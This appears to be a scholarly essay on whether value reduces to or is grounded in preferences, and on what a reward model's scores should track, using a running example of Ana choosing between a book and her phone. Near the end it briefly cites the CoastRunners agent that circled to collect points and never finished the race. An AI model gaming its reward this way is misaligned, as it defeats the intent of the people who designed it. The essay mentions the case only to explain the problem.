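If P grounds V, they must be different facts, but this rules out reduction only if a reduction leaves a single fact. The example of squares suggests that two facts can remain. A figure is a square in virtue of being a rectangle with equal sides, and that is also what it is to be a square. Similarly, hydrogen chloride is an acid in virtue of donating protons, and (on one definition) to be an acid just is to donate protons. From cases like these, Rosen infers what he calls the grounding-reduction link: if A's being the case reduces to B's being the case, and A is the case, then B grounds A.

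The link leads to a puzzle. If being a square just is being a rectangle with equal sides, then the fact that a figure is a square seems to be the same fact as its being a rectangle with equal sides. But the link makes one of them the ground of the other, so that fact would have to ground itself.

Rosen's solution is that facts have constituents, roughly as sentences have words. Suppose that to be the number 2 is to be the successor of 1. The number 1 appears in this definition, but it isn't part of the number 2. The fact that 2 is prime therefore contains the number 2, while the fact that the successor of 1 is prime contains the number 1 and the relation of succession. These are different facts about the same number. Rosen treats properties the same way. Being a square is being a rectangle with equal sides, but the fact that a figure is a square contains the property of being a square, while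 the fact that it is a rectangle with equal sides contains the simpler properties that define it. Because these facts are different, the second can ground the first without any fact grounding itself.

On this view, two facts can differ even when the properties involved are identical. This depends on dividing facts very finely. Someone who thinks two descriptions pick out the same fact whenever they ascribe the same property to the same thing will say there is only one fact about the square, so there is no second fact for it to ground.

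The solution also requires a definition with parts. Suppose that to be better for Ana is to be what she would prefer if she knew what each evening would be like. The fact that she would prefer the book if she knew this is complex, with her preference and the condition about knowledge among its constituents, and it can ground the simple fact that the book is better for her. Now suppose instead that "better for" and "preferred by" are two names for one relation, and that nothing more can be said about it. Swapping the names gives a fact with the same constituents in the same arrangement, which is the same fact. A designer who takes this view can't also say that the book is better for Ana *because* she prefers it, any more than one can say that Mark Twain wrote novels because Samuel Clemens did.

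McPherson and Plunkett describe a view, which they call the Painful Hypothesis, that involves identity without grounding. It treats badness and painfulness as a single property that is natural and fundamental. On this hypothesis, nothing more basic makes an experience painful, so nothing makes it bad either.

Paul Audi rejects Rosen's link and holds that reduction excludes grounding. Bader, who cites Audi, gives the reason in *Grounding, reduction, and analysis*, which is that reducing a property means finding a property it is identical to, and nothing is identical to its own ground. Identity also always pairs one thing with one thing, but grounding need not. Several preferences might together make an evening better for Ana, and different preferences might do so on different evenings.

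The dispute depends partly on what "reduction" means. *On the grounding-reduction link* distinguishes strict reduction, which is incompatible with grounding, from broad reduction, which is compatible with it. Rosen's link between reduction and grounding is therefore possible for broad reduction. But according to the paper, neither kind of reduction entails grounding, so someone who has reduced value to preference would still need a separate argument that preferences make things good.

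Bader offers another way for value to be grounded in preferences and also reduce to them. Suppose an evening can be better for Ana in exactly two ways. Either she prefers it both in the morning and at night, or she prefers it in the morning and wants to keep to her morning preferences. The preferences that make an evening better for her are then exactly those that give it the property of meeting at least one of these conditions. Bader argues that derivative properties are identical if they have the same grounds in the same way, so being better for Ana would be this complex property. Her morning preference, her preference at night and her wish to keep to the morning one would ground that property, but none of them would be identical to it. Value would therefore reduce to a complex fact about preferences that is grounded in simpler ones, and no fact would ground itself.

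Bader's argument requires the complex property to still be of the right kind. A combination of properties can differ in kind from its parts. For example, joining two non-disjunctive properties with "or" gives a disjunctive one, so disjunctive properties don't reduce to the non-disjunctive properties that ground them. This is probably a minor obstacle here, since a combination of facts about what Ana prefers is still a fact about what she prefers. Bader also requires the grounding to be metaphysical, a much more contentious requirement in the case of value.

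### Grounding without reduction

Facts about what grounds what usually have an explanation of their own. In Rosen's example, a ball is blue in virtue of being cerulean. Being cerulean makes the ball blue because cerulean is a shade of blue, and to be blue is to have some shade of blue. The nature of blueness therefore explains why being cerulean grounds being blue.

Rosen asks whether this must always be so. He considers a view inspired by G. E. Moore, the philosopher who argued in 1903 that goodness cannot be defined. On this view, every right act is right because it produces more happiness than the alternatives. But happiness is no part of the nature of rightness, so someone could fully understand what rightness is without knowing anything about happiness. It would be an exceptionless law that happiness makes acts right, but nothing in the nature of rightness or happiness would explain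 that law. Rosen calls such laws Moorean connections.

One objection to Moorean connections draws on Kit Fine's suggestion that every necessary truth has its source in the natures of things. A Moorean connection would be necessary without such a source. Rosen replies that one could treat the basic laws of grounding as a second source of necessity. He admits that this is untidy but doesn't find it clearly objectionable, and he tentatively concludes that we can't rule Moorean connections out.

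If they are possible, Ana's preferences could fully ground what is better for her without value reducing to preference. A complete list of what makes her evenings better would contain only her preferences. We still couldn't learn from it what being better for someone is, just as Moore couldn't learn what rightness is from a complete list of the acts that produce the most happiness.

### The open question argument

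Moore argued that goodness is indefinable. Whatever natural property someone proposes as a definition, such as being pleasant, a person can know that something has it and still sensibly ask whether that thing is good. By contrast, nobody who understands the words can sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. If "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be equally pointless, and it isn't. Moore concluded that goodness is not pleasantness or any other natural property.

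The same test seems to count against defining what is good for Ana by her preferences. A friend who knows that she prefers to spend the evening on her phone can still ask whether that is better for her.

The standard reply is that an open question shows at most that two words or concepts differ, and they may still pick out the same thing. Before anyone knew water's chemical composition, a competent speaker could have wondered whether water was H₂O, and it is. According to McPherson and Plunkett, a standard diagnosis is that Moore's argument shows something about evaluative thought and language rather than about value itself. Rosen's account of reduction also allows for this, because it doesn't require the two sides to be synonymous.

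The reply defeats the argument as a proof, but it doesn't show that value reduces to preference. Fine thinks the cases differ because what it is to be water requires a link with H₂O, while nothing in what it is to be pain, or in what it is to be bad, requires pain to be bad. A defender of reduction would say that Fine has overlooked part of what badness is. It is hard to see how to settle this. Chemists could support their claim by showing that water's composition explains how it boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Defenders of reducing value to preference have no such evidence, and have to rely on how well the reduction accounts for people's judgements about particular cases.

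### What non-naturalists deny

Non-naturalists, who follow Moore, hold that value is of its own kind and that no purely scientific picture of the world would include it. Many of them put this in terms of grounding, saying that natural facts don't fully ground facts about value. If that were the right way to state non-naturalism, anyone who said that Ana's preferences fully ground the fact that an evening is better for her would be rejecting it.

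In *What is Moorean Non-naturalism?*, Leary (2019) argues that this misdescribes the view. If producing the most happiness makes acts right, something has to explain why it does, and a fact that had nothing to do with rightness couldn't. Some fact about rightness will therefore always lack a full explanation in other terms. But a parallel argument applies to biology, where few people would conclude that life is in a category of its own. Non-naturalists could restrict their claim to particular facts, such as the fact that this act is right. That would exclude Moore, who wrote in 1942 that whether a thing is good depends on, and follows from, its natural properties.

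Moore was mainly concerned with what goodness is. He had in mind the kind of definition that describes a horse by its legs, head, heart and liver and how they fit together, and he denied that goodness had any parts to describe. Leary therefore states non-naturalism in terms of essence, meaning the truths directly about what a thing is. On this view, some evaluative properties have essences that are not built up from natural or other non-evaluative properties, and that don't include any non-evaluative condition sufficient for having the evaluative property.

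A naturalist about Ana's good could hold that being better for her just is satisfying some condition on her preferences. A more modest naturalist could say that no definition of "better for" is available, but that part of what it is for an evening to be better for Ana is that her preferring it is enough to make it so. Leary is unsure whether this modest position is coherent, because someone could join all the sufficient conditions with "or" and call the result a definition. A non-naturalist in Leary's sense would say that preference is no part of what it is to be better for someone, but could still accept that Ana's preferences fully ground what is better for her.

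McPherson and Plunkett use the Painful Hypothesis against an earlier version of Leary's formulation. If painfulness is a fundamental natural property, it has no definition in other terms and no more basic conditions suffice for it, so the formulation classifies it as non-natural. They think we can use essence and grounding to identify which properties are fundamental, but that non-naturalists are claiming that value is unlike anything else. This is a good objection to the label, but it doesn't affect the distinction that matters for Ana, between what it is for an evening to be better for her and what makes one evening better than another.

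### Why would preferences make anything better?

If the nature of value doesn't involve preference, it is puzzling that preferring an evening makes it better, and always does. A reductionist can explain this easily, since on that view being better is being preferred. A non-naturalist who follows Rosen can only say that a basic law connects the two. Accepting one such law may be reasonable, but the non-naturalist then has less to say to someone who doubts that preferences matter in this way.

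Leary proposes an explanation that uses what she calls hybrid properties. The nature of pain might include both that the firing of certain nerve fibres suffices for pain and that anyone in pain is experiencing something bad. The nature of pain would then link the nerves to badness, even though the nature of badness doesn't involve nerves or pain. One could try a similar explanation for Ana. The nature of fulfilment might include both that spending an evening as one prefers is fulfilling and that a fulfilling evening is better for the person who has it.

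McPherson and Plunkett object that this kind of explanation is too easy to give. A similar one would work for being funny, which people are much less inclined to regard as a property of its own kind. The proposal is also unlikely to persuade anyone who needed an explanation, because someone who doubts that getting what Ana prefers makes her evening better will probably also doubt that there is a property of fulfilment with both these features.

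### Fine's normative grounding

Fine avoids the demand for a metaphysical explanation by distinguishing three kinds of grounding. A ball is red and round in virtue of being red and being round, which is metaphysical grounding. A particle accelerates in virtue of the net force on it, which is natural grounding. An act is wrong in virtue of being done solely to cause harm, which Fine considers normative grounding. He doesn't think anyone can define normative grounding in terms of the other two.

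Bader argues that non-naturalists need to distinguish metaphysical from normative grounding. If Ana's preferences metaphysically ground what is better for her, one can construct a complex preference property that is grounded in the same things in the same way, and on Bader's account that property is identical to being better for her. If her preferences only normatively ground what is better for her, the two properties are grounded in the same things but in different ways, so they are distinct, even if no possible evening has one without the other.

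Berker thinks there is only one kind of grounding here. Suppose Ana's preference normatively grounds the fact that the book is better for her. That fact metaphysically grounds the fact that either the book is better for her or the moon is made of cheese, because an "either-or" fact holds in virtue of whichever part is true. It seems obvious that her preference then grounds the "either-or" fact as well. But if normative and metaphysical grounding were unrelated, it would be strange for them to combine into a chain like this.

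Berker compares this with size. Dallas is larger than New York in area, and New York is larger than Houston in population, but Dallas is smaller than Houston in both. Steps of different kinds can be combined when the relations have a common basis. If one person descends from a second through a line of mothers, and the second descends from a third through a line of fathers, the first is still a descendant of the third, because both relations consist of parent-child links. Berker makes a similar point about asymmetry. If one fact metaphysically grounds another, we don't expect the second to normatively ground the first, and we would have no reason for that expectation if the two relations were unrelated.

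Berker presents this as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. To argue that the relations are separate, Fine assumes that there are three distinct kinds of necessity, and that full grounds guarantee what they ground with the matching kind of necessity. Berker replies that one can reject either assumption, or accept both and hold that the kinds of necessity are systematically connected.

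Even if Berker is right, non-naturalists can say that what Fine calls normative grounding is ordinary grounding with a premise left out. On this view, Ana's preference makes the book better for her only together with the general principle that what a person prefers is better for them, and nothing further grounds that principle. Leary attributes a view of this form, about value in general, to David Enoch and T. M. Scanlon. Ana's preference would then be only part of what makes the book better, and a complete record of everyone's preferences would leave out the principle. Berker doubts that this works if the principle itself includes a "because". If what a person prefers is better for them *because* they prefer it, the preference is enough to make it better, and the principle isn't needed as an extra ground.

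Even if there is only one kind of grounding and preferences fully ground value, whether value reduces to preference depends on whether two different properties can have exactly the same grounds in the same way. Bader thinks they can't, which leads to reduction. Rosen leaves open that they can, which allows a Moorean connection between value and preference. Neither position is easy to refute, and we couldn't decide between them by examining Ana's choices or preferences.

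A reward model can often manage without the answer, because these views can agree on every score. Someone who identifies value with preference and someone who accepts only a Moorean connection would both have the model rank the book first whenever Ana prefers it. They disagree about what makes that ranking correct:

| Position | What it implies about Ana | What would make it correct to score the book above the phone |
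|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Better for Ana" and "preferred by Ana" are two names for one relation, so there is only one fact | Ana prefers the book, and there is no separate fact about value for her preference to explain |
| Reduction with grounding | To be better for Ana is to meet some condition on her preferences, such as being what she would prefer if informed | Her preferences meet the condition, which makes the book better for her and is also what its being better consists in |
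| Grounding without reduction | The book is better for Ana because she prefers it, but being better for someone is not itself a matter of preference | The book is better for her, a further fact that holds in virtue of her preference, perhaps together with a general principle |
| No grounding in preferences | Something else, such as how rested she will be, makes one evening better for her than another | That other thing favours the book, whatever she prefers, though her preference may be evidence of it |

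## Do preferences make things good, or only indicate what is good?

Suppose that Ana prefers the book to her phone at every hour, and that the book is better for her. It might be better because she prefers it, or she might prefer it because she has noticed what makes it better, such as how rested she feels the next day. Socrates asks a question of the same form in Plato's *Euthyphro*: do the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or is it pious because they love it? If something other than Ana's preferences makes an evening good for her, her preferences may still be useful evidence of which evenings are good.

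The constitutive view is that preferences make things valuable. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) defends a version called subjectivism, on which a person's desires ground what is good for them. The evidential view is that preferences only indicate what is valuable. The philosopher James Griffin held something close to this. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) reports that Griffin thought desires are subordinate to what is good, and that it is only reasonable to desire what is worth desiring.

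In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) describes the intuition behind the constitutive view: the standards for judging how well a person's life goes shouldn't be completely alien to that person's own ends. If nothing about reading could ever appeal to Ana, it would be strange to insist that reading was good for her. The evidential view fits better with how people make decisions. When Ana can't decide how to spend an evening, she thinks about the novel, the videos and tomorrow's early meeting, and hardly at all about her own preferences.

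### When a model overrules Ana

Suppose a reward model ranks the book first in the evening, although Ana picks the phone on 70 evenings out of 100. On the constitutive view, the model can be right about what is better for her only if her evening picks don't show the preference that counts. She might have pressed the wrong button or misunderstood the options, or her morning preference might have more authority. The evidential view allows all of these explanations, but on that view Ana's preference for the phone could also be sincere, settled and mistaken.

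Someone who accepts the evidential view can combine her preference with other evidence. Suppose the designer starts with no opinion about which option is better tonight, and believes that Ana's bedtime preference favours the better option 70% of the time. Tonight it favours the phone. Her sleep records favour the book, and the designer believes that such records point to the better option 80% of the time. If the two sources err independently, the odds that the book is better are

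(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 1.71

which is a probability of about 63%. The model should therefore rank the book first, even though the designer has no doubt that Ana prefers the phone.

On the constitutive view, this calculation makes no sense. If Ana's bedtime preference is the one that counts, and it makes the phone better for her, it can't also be only 70% reliable about whether the phone is better. The sleep records could still matter, but only as evidence about what she prefers, or what she would prefer if she knew how tired she would be.

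The evidential view also has a difficulty, because it must justify the assumption that Ana's preferences favour the better option 70% of the time. If the figure were 90%, the probability that the book is better would fall to 31% and the model should rank the phone first. The designer can't work out the right figure from Ana's choices alone, because checking it requires some other way of telling which option is better.

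### What a better-informed Ana would want

Few defenders of the constitutive view think that every actual preference makes its object good. Sobel gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be miserable. He also imagines having no desire to eat pineapple, though he would love it if he tried it. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995), a thirsty man wants to drink from a glass, not knowing that it contains poison. In each case the person would want something else if they knew more, and the new desire seems better.

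Many philosophers have therefore replaced actual preferences with idealised ones, the preferences a person would have under better conditions. Sobel traces this approach to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, in which the better of two options is the one people prefer when they are fully acquainted with both. Three later versions idealise preferences in different ways.

On Peter Railton's 1986 account, something is good for Ana if a fully informed version of her, considering the actual Ana's situation, would want the actual Ana to want it. The informed Ana advises the actual Ana rather than choosing for herself, because their situations are too different. For example, the informed Ana already knows how a novel ends and might not want to read it, but she could still want the actual Ana to read it.

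Shemmer finds a problem in this formula. The adviser can't want Ana to want something that would be irrational for her to want, and whether a new desire would be rational depends on how Ana could come to have it. The information that the adviser could reliably convey to the actual Ana therefore limits what the adviser can reasonably recommend. But some things might be good for Ana even though she could never have learned enough to want them rationally.

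In 1989, David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something he meant wanting to want it, and his ideal conditions required imagining it as fully as possible, but not knowing every fact. On this view, the phone's value to Ana depends on whether she would want to crave it after vividly imagining both kinds of evening, and her craving counts for little by itself.

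In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that a person has reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Being fully rational requires true beliefs and coherent desires, so a fully rational Ana would have to resolve the conflict between her morning and evening preferences. Smith also expected fully rational people to agree about what anyone should do in given circumstances, which can include the person's tastes. If he was right, the answer would depend much less on what Ana happens to want now than it does on Railton's view.

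A designer can't treat these versions as interchangeable. Suppose Ana knows exactly what both evenings are like but keeps changing her mind. More information wouldn't help her, but requiring her preferences to be coherent would force her to decide.

### Whether one adviser could know enough

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that appealing to fully informed preferences is unworkable, because some experiences can only be understood by having them, and having one can make it impossible to have another in the same way. His example is a first kiss. An adviser who has experienced hundreds of possible kisses can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody, so the adviser can't know what each possible first kiss would be like for that person.

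Sobel considered giving the adviser amnesia after each life, so that she could live the next one fresh, then restoring all her memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike living it. The process might also damage her judgement. An adviser who has known far better lives might regard the actual person's life as too poor to be worth continuing, as some people think they would feel about their lives after a severe brain injury.

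Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all one's possible lives, including the point of view one would have in each. She objects that a person's temperament and capacities affect how they experience a life. A devout Ana and a sceptical Ana would experience the same religious service differently, and an adviser with either temperament could miss what the other would find in it. If the adviser somehow had both temperaments, it would be unclear whether she was still Ana, or why Ana should defer to her.

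This last question concerns authority and would remain even if the adviser could know everything. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Murphy (1999) compares the objection to a complaint about John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people agree on principles without knowing their own place in society. Some critics ask why that agreement should bind real people, and Rosati asks a similar question about the desires of an imaginary adviser.

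One reply is to use several advisers. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, some of which then vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. This removes the need for a single standpoint, but somebody has to decide which versions get seats and how to count their votes. For example, a parliament with more morning Anas than evening Anas would probably favour the book.

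Rosati's objection about authority is that full-information accounts identify a person with their current motivations, and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu suggests counting personal ideals among those motivations. Ana's wish to be a reader would then be part of what her adviser has to respect, even on nights when it doesn't move her.

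The objections are strongest for choices between whole lives, such as whether to have children, and they matter less for a reward model with a narrow task. Ana has already spent many evenings reading the book and many on her phone, so an adviser comparing the two needs few experiences she hasn't had.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed an idealisation for a future superintelligent AI in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He distinguished a person's decision from their volition. If someone asks for box A because they believe it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, their decision is for box A and their volition is for box B.

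Yudkowsky wanted an AI system to extrapolate much further than this. It would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and interpret them as people would want it to.

The essay names three ways an extrapolation can become less trustworthy. Distance is how far the extrapolated wish is from anything the present person would recognise and accept. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how much it conflicts with itself. If Ana learned that half an hour of videos usually turns into two hours, she might agree at once to put her phone away, so the distance is short. After a century of further thought, she might want evenings she can't now imagine. The distance would then be long, and the spread probably large.

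Yudkowsky described what he wanted such a system to do, not how to build it, and warned readers that his ideas were still changing. He acknowledged that people's extrapolated wishes might not agree on much. They might also agree on something that people today would find terrible, so he discussed letting someone look at the outcome in advance and veto it. A veto would provide some protection, but it would return the final decision to a person who has not gone through the extrapolation. If the result looked terrible, that person couldn't easily tell whether the extrapolation had failed or they hadn't thought for long enough.

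The proposal can be a technique for finding a good enough approximation to what is good, rather than a theory of what is good. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* makes this distinction and classes coherent extrapolated volition as a technique. Some of Sobel's objections are then much weaker. The technique needs an adviser whose judgements are better than those of the person she advises, but she doesn't have to have experienced every possible first kiss. However, we can't say her judgements are better without some idea of what the technique is approximating.

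### Enoch's question

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what reason a defender of the constitutive view has for idealising preferences at all. In his analogy, someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check that their watch has a charged battery, because a working watch tracks the time more reliably. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be slow, and changing the battery could not make it more accurate.

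The same choice seems to arise for preferences. If Ana's preferences track something independent of them, it makes sense to give her information, let her sleep and ask again, since each step makes her preferences a better guide to it. If her preferences are what make an evening better for her, they can't be wrong about anything independent, so this reason for improving them disappears. Enoch concludes that the constitutive view faces a dilemma. If it uses actual preferences, it is well motivated but implies that the miserable marriage is good for the woman who wants it. If it uses idealised preferences, its verdicts are more plausible, but the obvious reason for idealising depends on the evidential view.

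Enoch considers other reasons for idealising preferences. One is that idealised preferences give the right answers. He replies that someone could devise many theories that give the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another reason is that people trust their preferences more when they are well informed. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that people believe, perhaps falsely, that information helps them track an independent value. He allows that a philosopher can avoid his objections by saying that ordinary thinking about value is confused, and proposing idealised preferences as a replacement that preserves what was useful in it. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because many prominent defenders of idealisation presented their theories this way.

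Enoch is a realist about value. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, describe his "Robust Realism", the view that normative facts exist in addition to natural ones. The watch argument doesn't depend on this view, since someone could accept the argument and give up idealising instead of becoming a realist.

### Sobel's reply and later ones

Sobel answers that the idealisation does have an independent fact to get right, but this fact is about what each option would actually be like, not about its value. For example, someone who wants to find out which flavour of ice cream they like best might clear their palate between tastes and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. These precautions make sense even if a flavour is their favourite only because they like it best, and whoever designs the test needn't have a winner in mind.

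Sobel argues that a person without accurate information desires an option as they falsely imagine it. For example, a woman may want a happy marriage to her sweetheart when no such marriage is available. If preferences make things good, it seems reasonable to give authority to preferences for things as they really are.

He also denies Enoch's claim that the constitutive view starts out favouring actual preferences. Enoch thinks that only what people actually want can be theirs in the way a person's good should be. But visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and they don't find it alienating that the answer may change what they want. Donald Hubin suggested a different solution, without imaginary preferences. Ana may have wanted relaxation all along and wrongly expected the phone to provide it. Her disappointment would show that she never wanted the phone for its own sake.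 Enoch objects that Hubin must still explain why only what people want for its own sake should count.

Another defence compares goodness to colour. Even if being red depends on how things look to people, we judge a jacket's colour by how it looks in daylight, not under an orange street lamp. Perhaps we can choose good conditions for preferences in the same way. In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro criticises Michael Smith's view because appreciating a moral value isn't like seeing a colour. A responsible person weighs many moral considerations against one another, whereas we can simply see that a jacket is red. The objection has less force for Ana's evenings than for morality, although she too may have several considerations to weigh.

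Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked the different roles that idealisation can play. He thinks subjectivism itself requires some idealisation, but not the kind that most subjectivists have offered. Enoch wasn't persuaded by Sobel, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems to work for missing information, but it doesn't justify every improvement that philosophers have proposed. It gives no reason to prefer the wishes of someone who thinks faster, has more willpower or has made all their desires consistent, unless these changes help them understand the options. Sobel can explain why Ana's corrected preference should count if she misjudges at bedtime how tired she will feel, or forgets at breakfast how pleasant the phone is after a hard day. But if she knows what both kinds of evening are like and still reverses her preference, his argument gives no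 reason to favor either her morning preference or her evening one.

### What choices are noisy about

Enoch's question also arises for developers who remove noise from choice data, because calling a choice noisy assumes that there is something it fails to reflect. If an option's score meant only how often people choose it, no choice could be a mistake, just as no watch could be slow if watches determined the time.

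It would be too quick to conclude that these developers must believe in value that is independent of preferences. The picks may be noisy about a stable preference. Suppose Ana always prefers the book but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, at random. If she makes the same comparison twice, her two picks will agree with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A developer who assumed that slips were random could infer a 10% slip rate from an 82% agreement rate without judging whether reading is good for her. The constitutive view allows this correction because her picks are evidence of her preference, even if her preference is what makes the book better.

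Like the Boltzmann model, this method can't detect an error that someone makes most of the time. If tiredness causes Ana's 70 phone picks, repeating the comparison when she is equally tired will reproduce the mistake. Repetition only measures how unstable her picks are.

Enoch's question becomes harder to avoid when developers try to improve the preferences they collect. They might hire experts, give raters time to look things up, or discard hurried judgements. For a factual question, such as who is president, the watch argument supports all three changes, because the answer doesn't depend on the raters. For a poem about a goldfish, a developer who believes that poems are good because readers like them can still follow Sobel and make sure raters read the poem properly. But the developer would need a further reason to replace ordinary readers with professional poets. The poets might notice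 features that ordinary readers would also enjoy once someone pointed them out. Or they might just like different poems, in which case using them would change what the scores measure without making the scores more accurate.

### What the is-ought gap forbids

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The usual lesson is that purely factual premises can't entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. If Ana picks the phone on 70 evenings out of 100, it doesn't follow that an app ought to leave her phone on. The conclusion does follow if we add the premise that the app ought to allow whatever she usually picks in the evening, but her picks don't establish that premise.

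In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies this to every method that learns values from data. A person who picks one answer over another might be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence future AI systems. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that no amount of behavioural data would resolve the ambiguity, because what people choose is logically distinct from what they ought to choose.

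There are two gaps here. The first is between Ana's behaviour and her psychology. Whether she picked the phone on a whim or from a deep commitment is a factual question, but it may be hard to answer, and answering it from her behaviour requires assumptions about how people err. The second is Hume's gap between what is the case and what ought to be. Even a complete and correct account of Ana's psychology wouldn't entail that anyone ought to give her what she wants.

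The is-ought gap concerns entailment, so facts can still be evidence about what ought to be done. A doctor who believes that patients ought to avoid pain can learn a great deal about what to do from their complaints. The gap is also compatible with the constitutive view. If being better for Ana consists in satisfying her informed preferences, facts about those preferences settle what is better for her, even though one description doesn't logically entail the other. But the gap does rule out learning the constitutive view itself from the same choice data. Spizzirri makes a similar point about assistance games, in which an AI system tries to learn a person's utility function by interacting with them. Assuming that people's values take the form of a utility function moves the is-ought gap without closing it.

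Even when we know which option is better, we still have to decide what is right or required. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish evaluative categories, such as good and better, from deontic ones, such as right, wrong and required. Goodness comes in degrees, but on their account rightness doesn't. A reward model's scores also come in degrees, so they are more naturally read as claims about what is better. A designer could accept that the book is better for Ana by two points and still deny that the app ought to silence her phone, because how she spends her evening is up to her.

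Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise the usual way of making learning agents moral, which is to let people train them without asking whether those people provide suitable information. They add that an agent trained this way can offer no real justification for its actions beyond having maximised its reward. A developer could offer a better justification by stating the premise that connects the raters' choices to the conclusion.

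### Realism without a method

Moral realists believe that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks about them. Spizzirri treats realism as a possible way out of the difficulty, since rich enough data about human behaviour might track such facts. The task would then be to estimate the right values rather than specify them. But Spizzirri argues that realists disagree radically about what the moral facts are, and that we would have no way of knowing whether a model had tracked those facts or only the biases of the people in the data. Even if realism is true, it doesn't provide a method for getting from behaviour to correct values.

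The conclusion is right, but realism isn't quite the escape that Spizzirri describes. A realist can accept the is-ought gap. G. E. Moore was a realist and insisted that nobody could define goodness in natural terms. Realism's rivals also require estimation. On Railton's theory, a designer has to estimate what a fully informed Ana would want the actual Ana to want, and can't ask the fully informed Ana either.

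Estimation may also be possible without an independent standard. The first people to make thermometers had no list of true temperatures to check them against, but they made progress partly by finding out which instruments gave consistent readings and agreed with others of the same design. Similarly, a designer could compare Ana's bedtime preferences with her sleep, her regrets the next day and the judgement of friends who know her well. If all of these favoured the book, the designer would have some reason to trust her bedtime preference less than 70%. The comparison helps only if the sources don't share a bias. Ana and her friends may all have learned that books are respectable and phones are a waste of time, in which case they would agree even if it were false.

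Constructivists hold that moral truths result from a rational procedure and don't exist independently of it. Spizzirri uses Christine Korsgaard as an example and considers constructivism a stronger reply than realism because, unlike realism, it provides a method. A developer could encode the procedure and use it to produce the values. But Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas defend different procedures, and behavioural data can't show which is correct. Spizzirri adds that a procedure might give different results in a world that AI has transformed.

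The disagreement over procedures is a serious problem. In Ana's case, Armstrong's proposal to synthesise her conflicting preferences would rank the book or the phone first depending on how it weighted them. The point about a changing world is weaker, because if the procedure determines what is right, a different result in different circumstances may be the right one there. That point would be an objection only to a developer who ran the procedure once and kept using the old answer.

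Spizzirri proposes that an AI system stay connected to the "normative domain", meaning the continuing human practice of moral reasoning and revision, not moral truth independent of it. The system would revise its goals and moral concepts through this connection while operating, which would help with outdated values. It wouldn't close the is-ought gap, as Spizzirri acknowledges, because what people currently argue and accept is still a fact about them. Whole societies have accepted slavery, and a system connected to their moral reasoning might have accepted it too.

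Some philosophers reject moral facts. Error theorists think that people use moral claims to describe such facts, and that these claims are false because there are none. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims mainly express attitudes. If error theory is extended to value in general, no reward model is right about what is better for Ana, although it could still be right about what she prefers. For a non-cognitivist, someone who calls the model's ranking a correction is mainly endorsing the ranking, and can still give reasons for endorsing it.

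In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that such theories may need substantial revision if AI systems ever have ethics of their own. Lu would count a system as having its own ethics if it could work out its own moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them when they conflict. Lu thinks current systems don't qualify because what people call their ethics extends the ethics of the people who design and use them. If so, a reward model's disagreement with Ana isn't an independent moral opinion, and whoever relies on its ranking will have to defend its designers' assumptions.

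## What could a reward model aim at other than preferences?

A designer who doubts that Ana's preferences settle what is better for her needs something else for the reward model's scores to be right about. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six possible targets for an AI system that serves one person. Suppose that Ana tells an app at breakfast to keep her phone off tonight, then reaches for the phone at bedtime. What the app should do depends on the target:

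| Target | What the app might do | Where Ana's preferences enter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what she tells it to do | Keep the phone off, even if a hospital is trying to call her | Only through the words she chose |
| Expressed intentions: what she meant | Block videos but let urgent calls through | As a guide to what she meant |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour shows she prefers | Leave the phone on, since she usually picks it in the evening | As the target |
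| Informed preferences: what she would want if rational and informed | Whatever she would want if she knew how each evening would go | As the target, after correction |
| Interests: what is best for her, objectively speaking | Whatever leaves her better off, perhaps in sleep and friendships | As evidence, and through her interest in running her own life |
| Values: what the app morally ought to do | Keep the phone off, but only because she asked | As a limit, if the chosen principles include one |

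### Gabriel's objections

Literal obedience is the easiest target to reject. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent trained to maximise its score circled to collect points and never finished the race. Aiming at intentions avoids such results, but people can intend harmful things, or form sensible intentions based on false beliefs. A system that works much faster than people can direct it would also face choices that nobody had formed an intention about.

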